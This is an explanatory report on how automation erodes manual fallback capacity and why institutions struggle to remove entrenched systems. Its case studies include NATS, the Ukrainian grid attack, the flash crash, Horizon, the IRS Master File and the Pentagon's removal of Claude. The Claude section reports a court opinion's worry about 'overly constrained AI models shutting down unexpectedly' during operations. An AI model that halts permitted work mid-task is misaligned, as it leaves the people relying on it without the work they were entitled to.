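Some of the figures that Park and colleagues give for lost skill do not measure it. They treat a report that 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks as a 38% loss of capability, but the share of pilots who fail is different from the amount of skill each has lost. If every pilot got 5% worse at a task that many had only just been passing, 38% might fail it. The paper they cite for the figure is about pilots' thoughts in flight, and if the figure comes from the sixteen-pilot study, it amounts to six people. For navigation, they convert a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%, though the size of a decline cannot be worked out from a correlation. For education, they use the 17% gap between Bastani's students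 and classmates who had never had AI, which reflects skill the students had not learned rather than skill they had lost.

Park and colleagues mainly test their model on mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The average score across the OECD fell from 500 to 472 in that time. They use the spread of internet access as a proxy for AI, since almost all of the testing took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters. But the countries started from very different scores and mostly changed little, so a flat line from each country's first score would probably also explain much of the variation. Park and colleagues count each country's starting level as a parameter in the rival model they reject, but not in their own, which needs those starting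 levels too. The link with internet access could also reflect something else that changed in the same countries. The overall decline was smaller than their model predicted, but they took this as support too, arguing that calculator-level tools are in the safe range.

Park and colleagues also estimate the ability of real AI systems by comparing their scores on four professional and academic tests with those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold applied to work as a whole, people who use such systems heavily should be losing nearly all of their ability. METR's programmers showed no sign of this in early 2026, though the simulation does not specify how many years the collapse should take. Park and colleagues rightly describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

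### An institution can lose a skill that nobody forgets

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, but control of a key resource usually belongs to an institution. An institution can hire people who have the skill, train others, and write down how the work is done. It also doesn't need everyone to stay skilled. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, the population kept more of its capability than their equations for an average person implied, because some people used little AI and stayed good at the work. A hospital with five such doctors out of twenty could handle urgent cases without AI, even if it could not treat all its patients that way.

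Institutions are more vulnerable than individuals because they can lose a skill through staff turnover even if no one forgets it. Suppose 4% of an agency's caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements all learn the job with the software deciding. After 17 years, half of the staff have never decided a case themselves. Bainbridge described this later generation of operators. Because of them, the results for students and inexperienced doctors matter more than those for doctors with 27 years of experience. So far, those results depend on the design of the tool. Students who received answers from the AI learned less, while the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who still had to do the examination, were no worse for having used it.

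An organisation that has lost skills can hire people who have them only while other institutions still train people. Records are of limited help. Bainbridge argued that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. New caseworkers could learn from an agency's old case files what their predecessors decided, and perhaps why, but they would still need cases to practise on and somebody able to correct them.

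Research on whole organisations is at an early stage. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) models firms that can get stuck in an "automation trap", where they invest too little in work that uses people's judgement, partly because trained workers can take their skills to another employer. The supporting data come from a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in 2019 and 2020, in which firms with better management practices tended to innovate more. The data do not measure whether a firm could resume a task it had automated.

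### Does it matter if the AI is better?

Losing a skill often does not matter. Staff at the grid operator PJM, for example, do not need to be good with a slide rule. Where a system is more accurate than people and almost always available, it may be better to lose the skill than to spend time maintaining it.

Suppose an AI gets 95 cases in 100 right, people in practice get 90, and people out of practice get 70. If people need to handle a tenth of the cases to stay in practice, this loses half a correct decision per 100 while the system is working and gains 20 per 100 when it is down. Practice is therefore worthwhile only if the system is down for more than about 2.4% of the time, or nine days a year. If a mistake during an outage does a hundred times as much harm as one on an ordinary day, two hours a year is enough. A clinic can usually postpone a colonoscopy until the software is working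 again, but the crew of an aircraft in flight has to rely on whatever skill it has.

It can also be hard to tell whether the AI is an improvement. According to Budzyń and colleagues, a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the share of colonoscopies that detected an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found one in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it. That difference might be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the trials overstated the benefit because the doctors working without AI had already grown used to having it, and so may have done worse without it.

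The people who supervise an AI face the same difficulty every day. Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation may install a computer because human judgement is not good enough, then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She called this an impossible task. Practised people can at least spot some of the computer's mistakes. Once nobody can do the work well, an organisation has little way to tell whether the AI still does it better than practised people would.

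## Can markets, air traffic and power grids still be run by hand?

Staff who still know how to do a job may be unable to take it back from a machine because there is too much of it. One way to measure a manual fallback is to divide the work people could do without the system by the work the system normally does. If a benefits agency's software decides 1,000 claims a day and its staff could decide 50, manual capacity is 5% of normal load. Failures in air traffic control, electricity supply and financial markets show that this share can vary widely.

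### Seven terminals for Britain's flight plans

British air traffic controllers still direct aircraft themselves. They need each aircraft's type, speed and route, which airlines file in a flight plan. A European centre distributes the plans, then software at NATS, the company that controls aircraft crossing UK airspace, works out which part of each route lies in that airspace and sends the details to the controllers' workstations. Before computers did this, assistants wrote the details of each flight on strips of paper.

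On the morning of 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, whose code is DVL. Deauville in France has the same code, and the European flight planning centre had added it to the route as a point just beyond UK airspace. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, but it ran the same software and shut down when it received the same plan. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds, according to *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority appointed. The software had already processed more than 15 million plans,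 none of which had this combination of features.

At busy times the software handled 700 to 800 plans an hour. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand, roughly 8% as many. They had seven terminals, which NATS normally used to correct the few plans the software rejected. Sixty plans an hour across seven terminals is about seven minutes per plan, so NATS would have needed more than 90 terminals to keep up with 800 an hour.

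In practice, staff could accept even fewer flights, because aircraft already in the air kept changing speed, height and route, and controllers needed those changes more urgently than new plans. The system held four hours of processed plans, which ran out at 12:32. The limit on flights using UK airspace fell from 360 an hour at 11:00 to 60 at about 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

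The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no report of a safety incident caused directly by the failure, so the fallback protected the aircraft that were flying. But the fallback could not sustain the airlines' timetables, even though the controllers were as skilled as the day before.

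The panel asked NATS about expanding manual capacity. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. It added that so much typing would cause an unacceptable number of errors, and that airlines change their plans more often during a disruption, which increases the work. The panel agreed that the expansion was not justified on grounds of safety or cost, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

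On cost alone, the decision was closer than it sounds. If the extra staff could have prevented all the damage, they would have paid for themselves with one such failure every seven to nine years. They could not have, because running at 80% capacity on a busy day would still have meant delaying or cancelling many flights. But the estimate came from NATS, which would have had to employ the staff, while airlines and passengers bore most of the cost of the failure. The objection about errors is stronger, because two hundred people who did the job for real only once in several years would be badly out of practice. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who only watch.

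Faster repairs would have been a cheaper protection. The engineer needed for a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer found the solution in about half an hour, and automatic processing resumed less than two hours after the call. If NATS had called at nine o'clock, the repair might have been finished before the restrictions began at eleven, though the manufacturer benefited from checks NATS's engineers had made that morning.

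The panel also thought the software should have set aside the plan it could not process. In July 2024 the panel learned that the original 2018 version would have done so, passing the plan to staff and carrying on with the others. The manufacturer dropped this check, part of the manual fallback, when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had not known that the check existed and did not notice its removal.

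NATS also has a deadline for replacing its present system, because effectively everyone who can maintain it will have retired by 2030. NATS plans to replace it that year, having earlier planned to do so in the 2000s and then in 2015.

### Why Ukrainian crews could restore the power

Local electricity networks divide at substations, where large switches called breakers connect and disconnect the lines. Workers once operated the breakers on site, often following instructions given by telephone. Many companies now let dispatchers open and close them from a control centre. This automates much less judgement than PJM's software does, since a person still decides which breaker to operate.

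On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a study from a US programme on the security of industrial equipment. About 225,000 customers lost power. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a cybersecurity training organisation and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, describes how the attackers then tried to prevent a recovery. They wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded one company's call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

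Crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported soon afterwards that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The companies kept supplying electricity without their infected control systems. Two months later, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the companies were still running their networks under constraints.

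People could therefore supply practically all of the normal electrical load by hand, while NATS's staff could handle less than a tenth of their normal workload. Much of the difference is that electricity keeps flowing through a breaker after a crew closes it. SANS noted that a distribution network can lose its control system and continue to supply power unless something changes its state. Crews therefore had to make a few changes at each substation, while NATS's staff faced hundreds of new flight plans every hour. The crews also did not have to match generation to consumption, because other companies were still running the power plants and long-distance lines.

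The attack did no lasting harm to the Ukrainian networks, and it helped that the three companies had kept breakers that people could operate on site and crews who knew how to do it. But the networks were not simply old-fashioned. SANS and E-ISAC thought the companies were attractive targets partly because they had automated enough for an intruder to open many breakers remotely.

SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand, but it gave no figures. A rough calculation shows why the warning could be right. If each substation takes a crew one hour, including travel, 25 crews can restore 50 substations in two hours. A company that had cut its crews to five because it had remote control would need ten hours, even with equally skilled crews. With 500 substations, it would need 100 hours.

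Whether people can take over also depends on what the automation does. If remote switching fails, workers can travel to the equipment and switch it by hand, as they did before. But if software continuously adjusts thousands of batteries and solar panels to keep a local network within its limits, closing the breakers restores the connection without replacing those adjustments. The company might have to disconnect some of that equipment or some of its customers to make the network simple enough to run by hand.

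### When the trading floors closed

For most of the twentieth century, futures traders stood in a pit and made deals by shouting and using hand signals. They wrote each trade on a card, and clerks matched the two sides afterwards. An exchange's computer now matches buyers with sellers, and other software generates most of the orders. CME Group, which runs the main US futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when they handled only about 1% of its futures volume.

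Many people still trade futures, but few could do so without the exchange's computer. Haynes and Roberts (2019) studied CME trading for the US futures regulator in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*. Between November 2016 and October 2018, automated systems accounted for 74% of the volume in equity futures, and people entering orders on a screen accounted for 25%. About 1% was traded off the electronic market, in pits or in large, privately negotiated deals. If the exchange's computer failed, the people at screens would have nowhere to send their orders, so the share that could be traded by hand might be nearer to 1% than to 25%, at least until traders organised something else.

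Some smaller markets are much less automated. People at screens accounted for 76% of the volume in dairy futures, and all trading in CME's electricity futures took place off the electronic market.

In 1968, when the New York Stock Exchange traded about 13 million shares a day, brokers' clerks fell so far behind with the paperwork that the exchange closed on Wednesdays for about half the year. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US markets traded about 2 billion shares in twenty minutes, or about 13 million every eight seconds.

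### The flash crash

Those twenty minutes were part of the *flash crash*, in which US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash and, in a summary reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traced it to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

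The company had made a sale of at least that size within the previous year. That time it used people and several programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May it used one program, set to target 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute whatever the price, and the sale took about twenty minutes.

High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The contract's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

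At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contract regained more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the next three minutes, according to CME Group.

Meanwhile, shares in individual companies were getting into worse trouble. Many firms' trading programs stopped, as designed, after the sudden price moves so that people could assess the situation. Those people had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms left the market. Others traded by hand, but could cover only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

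This was a real test of a manual fallback, and the fallback contributed to the damage. One firm can safely stop trading while its staff think, but when many stopped together, almost nobody was left to buy. Some shares sold for a cent and others for as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. People could undo these trades only once trading had stopped. The SEC's chair later explained that officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel them after the market closed.

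### The power to stop

A *circuit breaker* in a financial market is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. The United States had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares, but orders went to other exchanges instead. CME Group gives the example of Accenture, whose shares sold for one cent elsewhere less than two minutes after New York had slowed trading in them.

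A halt therefore has to cover every exchange. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule under which all US exchanges would stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Under the market-wide rules in force in spring 2025, a fall of 7% or 13% would halt trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 20% would close the market until the next day, according to Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*. Automatic halts in single products are more common than market-wide ones. Several interrupted trading in CME's share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after the US government announced a pause in new tariffs, according to the data company Databento.

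Circuit breakers gave people back the power to stop trading, but not the ability to run it. People choose the thresholds beforehand, and software triggers the halt because a person would usually be too slow. During the halt, staff can check their data, change a program's settings or withdraw it. When trading resumes, software again places most of the orders and matches them all.

Stopping trading is a reasonable fallback for a stock market because most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell their shares. An air traffic service can hold aircraft on the ground, but it has to keep guiding those already in the air. An electricity company can't use stopping as a fallback, because a loss of supply is the failure it is trying to prevent.

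A single firm also needs to be able to stop its own software. Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had left an old, unused function in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a faulty installation of new code reactivated it. The SEC found that the system no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, according to the SEC's order against the firm. Knight lost more than $460 million.

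Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system and could have disconnected it, but they did not understand the fault. They first made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. Market-wide circuit breakers did little to help because they respond to falls in the whole market, while Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts. An automatic limit on the firm's own positions would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the cause.

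### How manual capacity shrinks when nobody forgets anything

The share of the load that people could handle depends on how many of them are available, how fast they work and how much work there is:

manual capacity as a share of load = (people × tasks each can do per day) / tasks arriving per day

Deskilling reduces only the amount of work people can do by hand. Suppose a benefits agency automates its decisions. This makes claims quick and cheap to process, so the government adds new benefits and the number of claims doubles. The agency later lets most of its caseworkers go, and those who remain become slower.

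| | Caseworkers | Claims each can decide per day | Claims arriving per day | Manual capacity as a share of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Claims double | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Most caseworkers leave | 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 10% |
| The rest lose a fifth of their speed | 20 | 8 | 2,000 | 8% |

The agency loses half of its fallback even before anyone leaves or forgets how to do the work. Training would raise it only from 8% to 10%. NATS would also lose half of its fallback if traffic doubled. Its staff could still enter 60 plans an hour, but that would cover less than 4% of a busy hour's load, down from 7.5%.

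Work often grows in this way because other people make plans that depend on the machine's capacity. An airline that can get its flight plans processed in seconds has no reason to schedule fewer flights to preserve a fallback that NATS may need once in several years. Futures markets offer some evidence of this. Haynes and Roberts found that contracts with large increases in automation generally also had large increases in volume, such as 52% for silver and 36% for crude oil from one two-year period to the next. But busy markets may also attract automated traders, and volume in the main S&P 500 contract fell while its automated share rose.

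A cyberattack in September 2025 tested another manual fallback by disabling check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplies to several European airports. Staff at Brussels Airport checked passengers in by hand, and the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The airport did much better than NATS, but partly because many passengers could still check in online.

METR's estimate that AI saved its returning developers 18% of their time gives a rough idea of how an AI service outage would affect programming. Without AI, they could do 82% as much work in the same hours, and probably less, because developers kept some tasks out of the experiment. That share would also fall if their employers came to expect the faster pace and hired fewer programmers, even if each one could program as well as before.

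People running a system by hand may also not need to match its normal load. Much of the trading in the flash crash consisted of fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth, and even on ordinary days some trades happen only because machines are racing one another. A market run by people would not need those trades. Some of the remaining work is also more urgent than the rest. During the NATS failure, staff exempted some priority flights from the restrictions. A capacity of thirty flights an hour ruined many holidays, but it might have been enough for ambulance flights and other emergencies.

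It makes more sense to judge a manual fallback by how much of the urgent work it can handle. An organisation can increase that share by deciding beforehand which work comes first, which costs much less than hiring hundreds of people. A full return to manual operation is harder because delayed work eventually has to be done. People would have to handle the whole load permanently, or the public would have to accept fewer flights, slower markets or fewer benefit decisions.

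## Why have governments struggled to remove systems they wanted gone?

When the software at NATS and Brussels Airport went down, everyone wanted it working again. But governments have also kept running systems that they knew were faulty or had decided to remove. The British Post Office has been trying to replace its accounting system for about a decade, and the US tax agency its main taxpayer file for about five decades. The Pentagon removed an AI model in seven months in 2026, against the wishes of many of its users. All three wanted different software and had no plan to return the work to people, so a loss of manual skill explains little of the delay.

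### Horizon's figures as proof

The British government owns the Post Office, and self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most of its branches. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from ICL, Fujitsu's British computer company. Horizon tracked how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money and told the subpostmaster to pay it.

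Managers who suspected the software had little way to show that it was wrong. Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped this requirement just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it didn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs containing that evidence. A manager could point only to the shortfall, which the prosecution was already using as evidence of theft.

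Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls of roughly £25,000. The Post Office sued him. In 2007 a judge accepted the figures from the Post Office's Horizon software and ordered him to pay the shortfall plus £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Other subpostmasters went to prison. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them of stealing between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it decided how far to trust software it had bought.

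In December 2019 the High Court ruled for 555 managers who had sued the Post Office. The court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the manager knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. The judge called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". He thought its successor was only slightly better, but found the version used since 2017 far more reliable. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest.

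A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version could produce errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained the fiction that the system's data was always accurate. The inquiry also heard of at least 13 people who may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

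### Why the Post Office still uses it

Before the 2019 judgment, the people with the authority to remove Horizon insisted that there was nothing wrong with it. They also had a reason not to investigate closely, because admitting a fault would have cast doubt on every debt and conviction that rested on its figures. Each new prosecution therefore made Horizon harder to remove, regardless of how difficult the software itself was to replace.

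Since the judgment, the obstacles have been more ordinary. About 11,500 branches use Horizon to sell stamps, pay out cash and take deposits for the high-street banks, so the Post Office cannot switch it off without closing the counters. The 2017 version is good enough to trade with, but in a 2024 survey for the inquiry, about seven in ten subpostmasters said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy since the start of 2020.

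The Post Office has tried several times to stop relying on Fujitsu for Horizon, its branch computer system. It hired IBM to replace the software used at the counters, but gave up in 2016 and stayed with Fujitsu. It tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's, but abandoned that as too difficult in 2022, after spending about £31 million. It also set out to build its own replacement, New Branch IT. The project's estimated cost rose from about £180 million to as much as £1.1 billion, and its expected finish slipped from 2025 to as late as 2030. The Post Office then decided to buy a ready-made system instead.

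After each failed attempt to replace Horizon, the Post Office had to make another deal with Fujitsu. In January 2024 Fujitsu promised not to bid for new government work during the inquiry, but it could still extend existing contracts. In late 2025 the Post Office extended the Horizon contract to March 2027, for about £41 million. It had little bargaining power, because no one else could have kept the branches open the following month.

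Buying a ready-made system has been slow too. Under British procurement rules, a public body that has chosen a supplier waits for a "standstill period" before signing, so that losing bidders can object. The Post Office extended this period in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). On 24 August, OneView Commerce (2026), a software company, announced that it had won the contract for a new point-of-sale system across the branches. To install it everywhere by the end of March 2027, the Post Office would have to convert more than 50 branches a day from the day of the announcement. Horizon will probably still be in use after that deadline as well, whether Fujitsu or another firm runs it.

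*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of Horizon claims and redress had passed £1.7 billion. That is well above even the £1.1 billion estimate for Horizon's replacement, New Branch IT. Taxpayers have so far carried most of the cost. The House of Commons business and trade committee wants Fujitsu to make an interim payment at once, Morning Star reports. An investigation is also starting into the software that some branches used before Horizon.

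### Sixty years of the Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps its authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts in a 1960s system called the Individual Master File. Much of it is in assembly language, in which a programmer spells out each small step for a particular kind of processor, and which few programmers still learn. The IRS wants to replace the file because it is hard to change, hard to connect to newer systems and increasingly hard to find staff for. Unlike Horizon, it has not been accused of recording debts that did not exist.

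| Attempt | Period | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration System | 1970s | Never built | Dropped in 1978 after objections about privacy and cost |
| Tax Systems Modernization | Late 1980s to 1997 | More than $3 billion, for many systems | Largely abandoned |
| Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) | About 2000 to 2011 | Part of a programme that had cost more than $2 billion by 2009 | Handled only simpler returns |
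| CADE 2 | Since 2009 | Part of a 2019 plan to spend $2.3–2.7 billion on many systems over six years | Faster processing and a new database, with the old code still at the centre |

The money in the table paid for much more than the Master File, so the table does not show what the failure to replace the file has cost.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the failure of the IRS's 1990s programme mainly on management. In a 1995 report, it found that the IRS was buying and building systems without a complete design for how they would fit together, and lacked the discipline to develop software on that scale. An IRS official admitted in 1997 that the systems did not work in the real world.

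The IRS took a more cautious approach with CADE, planning to move taxpayers out of the old file in stages, beginning with the simplest returns. The first stage arrived in 2004, about two and a half years late. By 2009 CADE was handling about 40 million returns, less than a third of the total, and the complicated returns still had to be moved. During the move, the IRS also had to run two systems and program every change in tax law twice. It decided to stop and start again with CADE 2.

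The new project's one clear success came in January 2012, when the IRS began processing most accounts daily instead of weekly, so refunds went out sooner. But it did this by changing how it ran the old file, and the improvement removed one of the best arguments for replacing that file. Even sensible patches make an old system more worth keeping, so the next replacement is harder to justify.

In 2016 GAO listed the file among the oldest systems in the federal government and noted that the IRS had general plans to replace it but no date. The IRS later set a target of 2030. In January 2023 GAO reported that the agency had suspended six modernisation projects, two of them essential to replacing the file, and had moved their staff to higher-priority work. The 2030 target no longer applied, and the IRS had not set a new one. The file was still in service in 2025.

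The IRS's tax-processing software is harder to replace than ordinary software for two reasons. Congress changes tax law nearly every year, and the people who know the old software best have to add those changes to it before the filing season opens. After the tax reform of December 2017, and again when the IRS sent out relief payments during the pandemic, that work had to come before the replacement. The new software also has to reproduce the old results almost perfectly. The IRS receives around 160 million individual returns a year, so a system that handled 99.9% of them correctly would still get 160,000 wrong.

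The old code is also more dependable than its age suggests. When IRS systems failed on the filing deadline in April 2018, the cause was storage hardware about eighteen months old. An IRS commissioner serves a five-year term, so one who pushes the replacement through risks a ruined filing season for benefits that go mostly to successors. Postponing the replacement for a year is nearly always defensible, and the IRS has been doing so for decades while the programmers who understand the old code retire.

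### The Pentagon and Claude

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been in the Pentagon's classified systems for two years at most when the department ordered its removal. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The military used it to search large datasets, write software and support operations, including those in Iran. Palantir, a US software company, had also built it into the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

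The dispute was about who decides what the military may do with a model. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the company insisted on two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that a spokesperson said neither had anything to do with current operations. The company argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger troops and civilians, and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. The Pentagon demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". It held that the law and the armed forces should settle what is permissible, and that a private company should not insert its own rules into the chain of command, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*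 (吳, 2026), an article from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. He allowed six months to move the services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal notice followed in early March and took effect immediately, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

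Officials knew that removing Claude would be disruptive. One had conceded to Axios in mid-February that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Another called disentangling Claude a "huge pain in the ass", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

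### Users who dragged their feet

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. The staff and contractors Reuters interviewed for the Air Force Times report mostly thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

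Waiting was a reasonable bet. If a settlement is likely, an agency that leaves early pays to leave and may have to pay again to return. Reuters found officials and contractors debating whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Anthropic's tools in a way they could quickly reverse. Senior officials sent mixed signals for months. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that as late as September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

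The technical work was also substantial. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Replacement systems need certification before they can run on classified or military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

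The removal took about seven months. Either Saunders was too pessimistic or the Pentagon moved much faster than usual. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does describe the migration as fast-tracked. Replacing the model inside an already approved platform may also need less scrutiny than bringing in a new platform.

Progress was uneven. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*,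 2026).

### When did Claude leave Maven?

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, about five weeks after the original target of late August. According to 吳, several people told the BBC that the military had kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them after integration is painful. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the same BBC story, attributes the delay to Claude's presence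 in several systems, including Maven.

Both accounts can be true if the last uses of Claude were outside Maven, in the 10% that Michael said was left. 吳's version of the BBC story refers to the military's main intelligence and data systems in general, which is consistent with this. But if Maven was still using Claude in the autumn, Michael was wrong. Neither account settles the question, because the BBC's sources were anonymous and Michael was defending his own department's policy.

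It is similarly hard to judge how much harm the change did. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the switch had not hampered operations. But Sankar's company did much of the switching, and the users who told Reuters the opposite in March had just lost a tool they liked. The replacements had also improved by September, so the resistance may have been reasonable in March, when the rivals were behind, and become mere habit by the autumn.

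### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures before her. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but held that it could not use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business. The designation under the other law stayed in force.

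On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court. In October, 17 former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling threatened every defence contractor, according to a later article by Vincent.

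The litigation had little direct effect on the removal, since even Anthropic's victory in California left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. It may have slowed the removal indirectly by sustaining hope that Claude would return.

### What held each removal back

| | Horizon | Individual Master File | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dependence | Branches cannot trade without it | Decades of tax rules in code that few people can read | Workflows and parts of Maven relied on it |
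| Certification | A minor factor | New code has to match the old results before a filing season | An outside estimate of 12 to 18 months, which proved too long |
| Contracts | Repeated extensions with Fujitsu | A minor factor | Terms of use caused the dispute; contractors had to rework their products |
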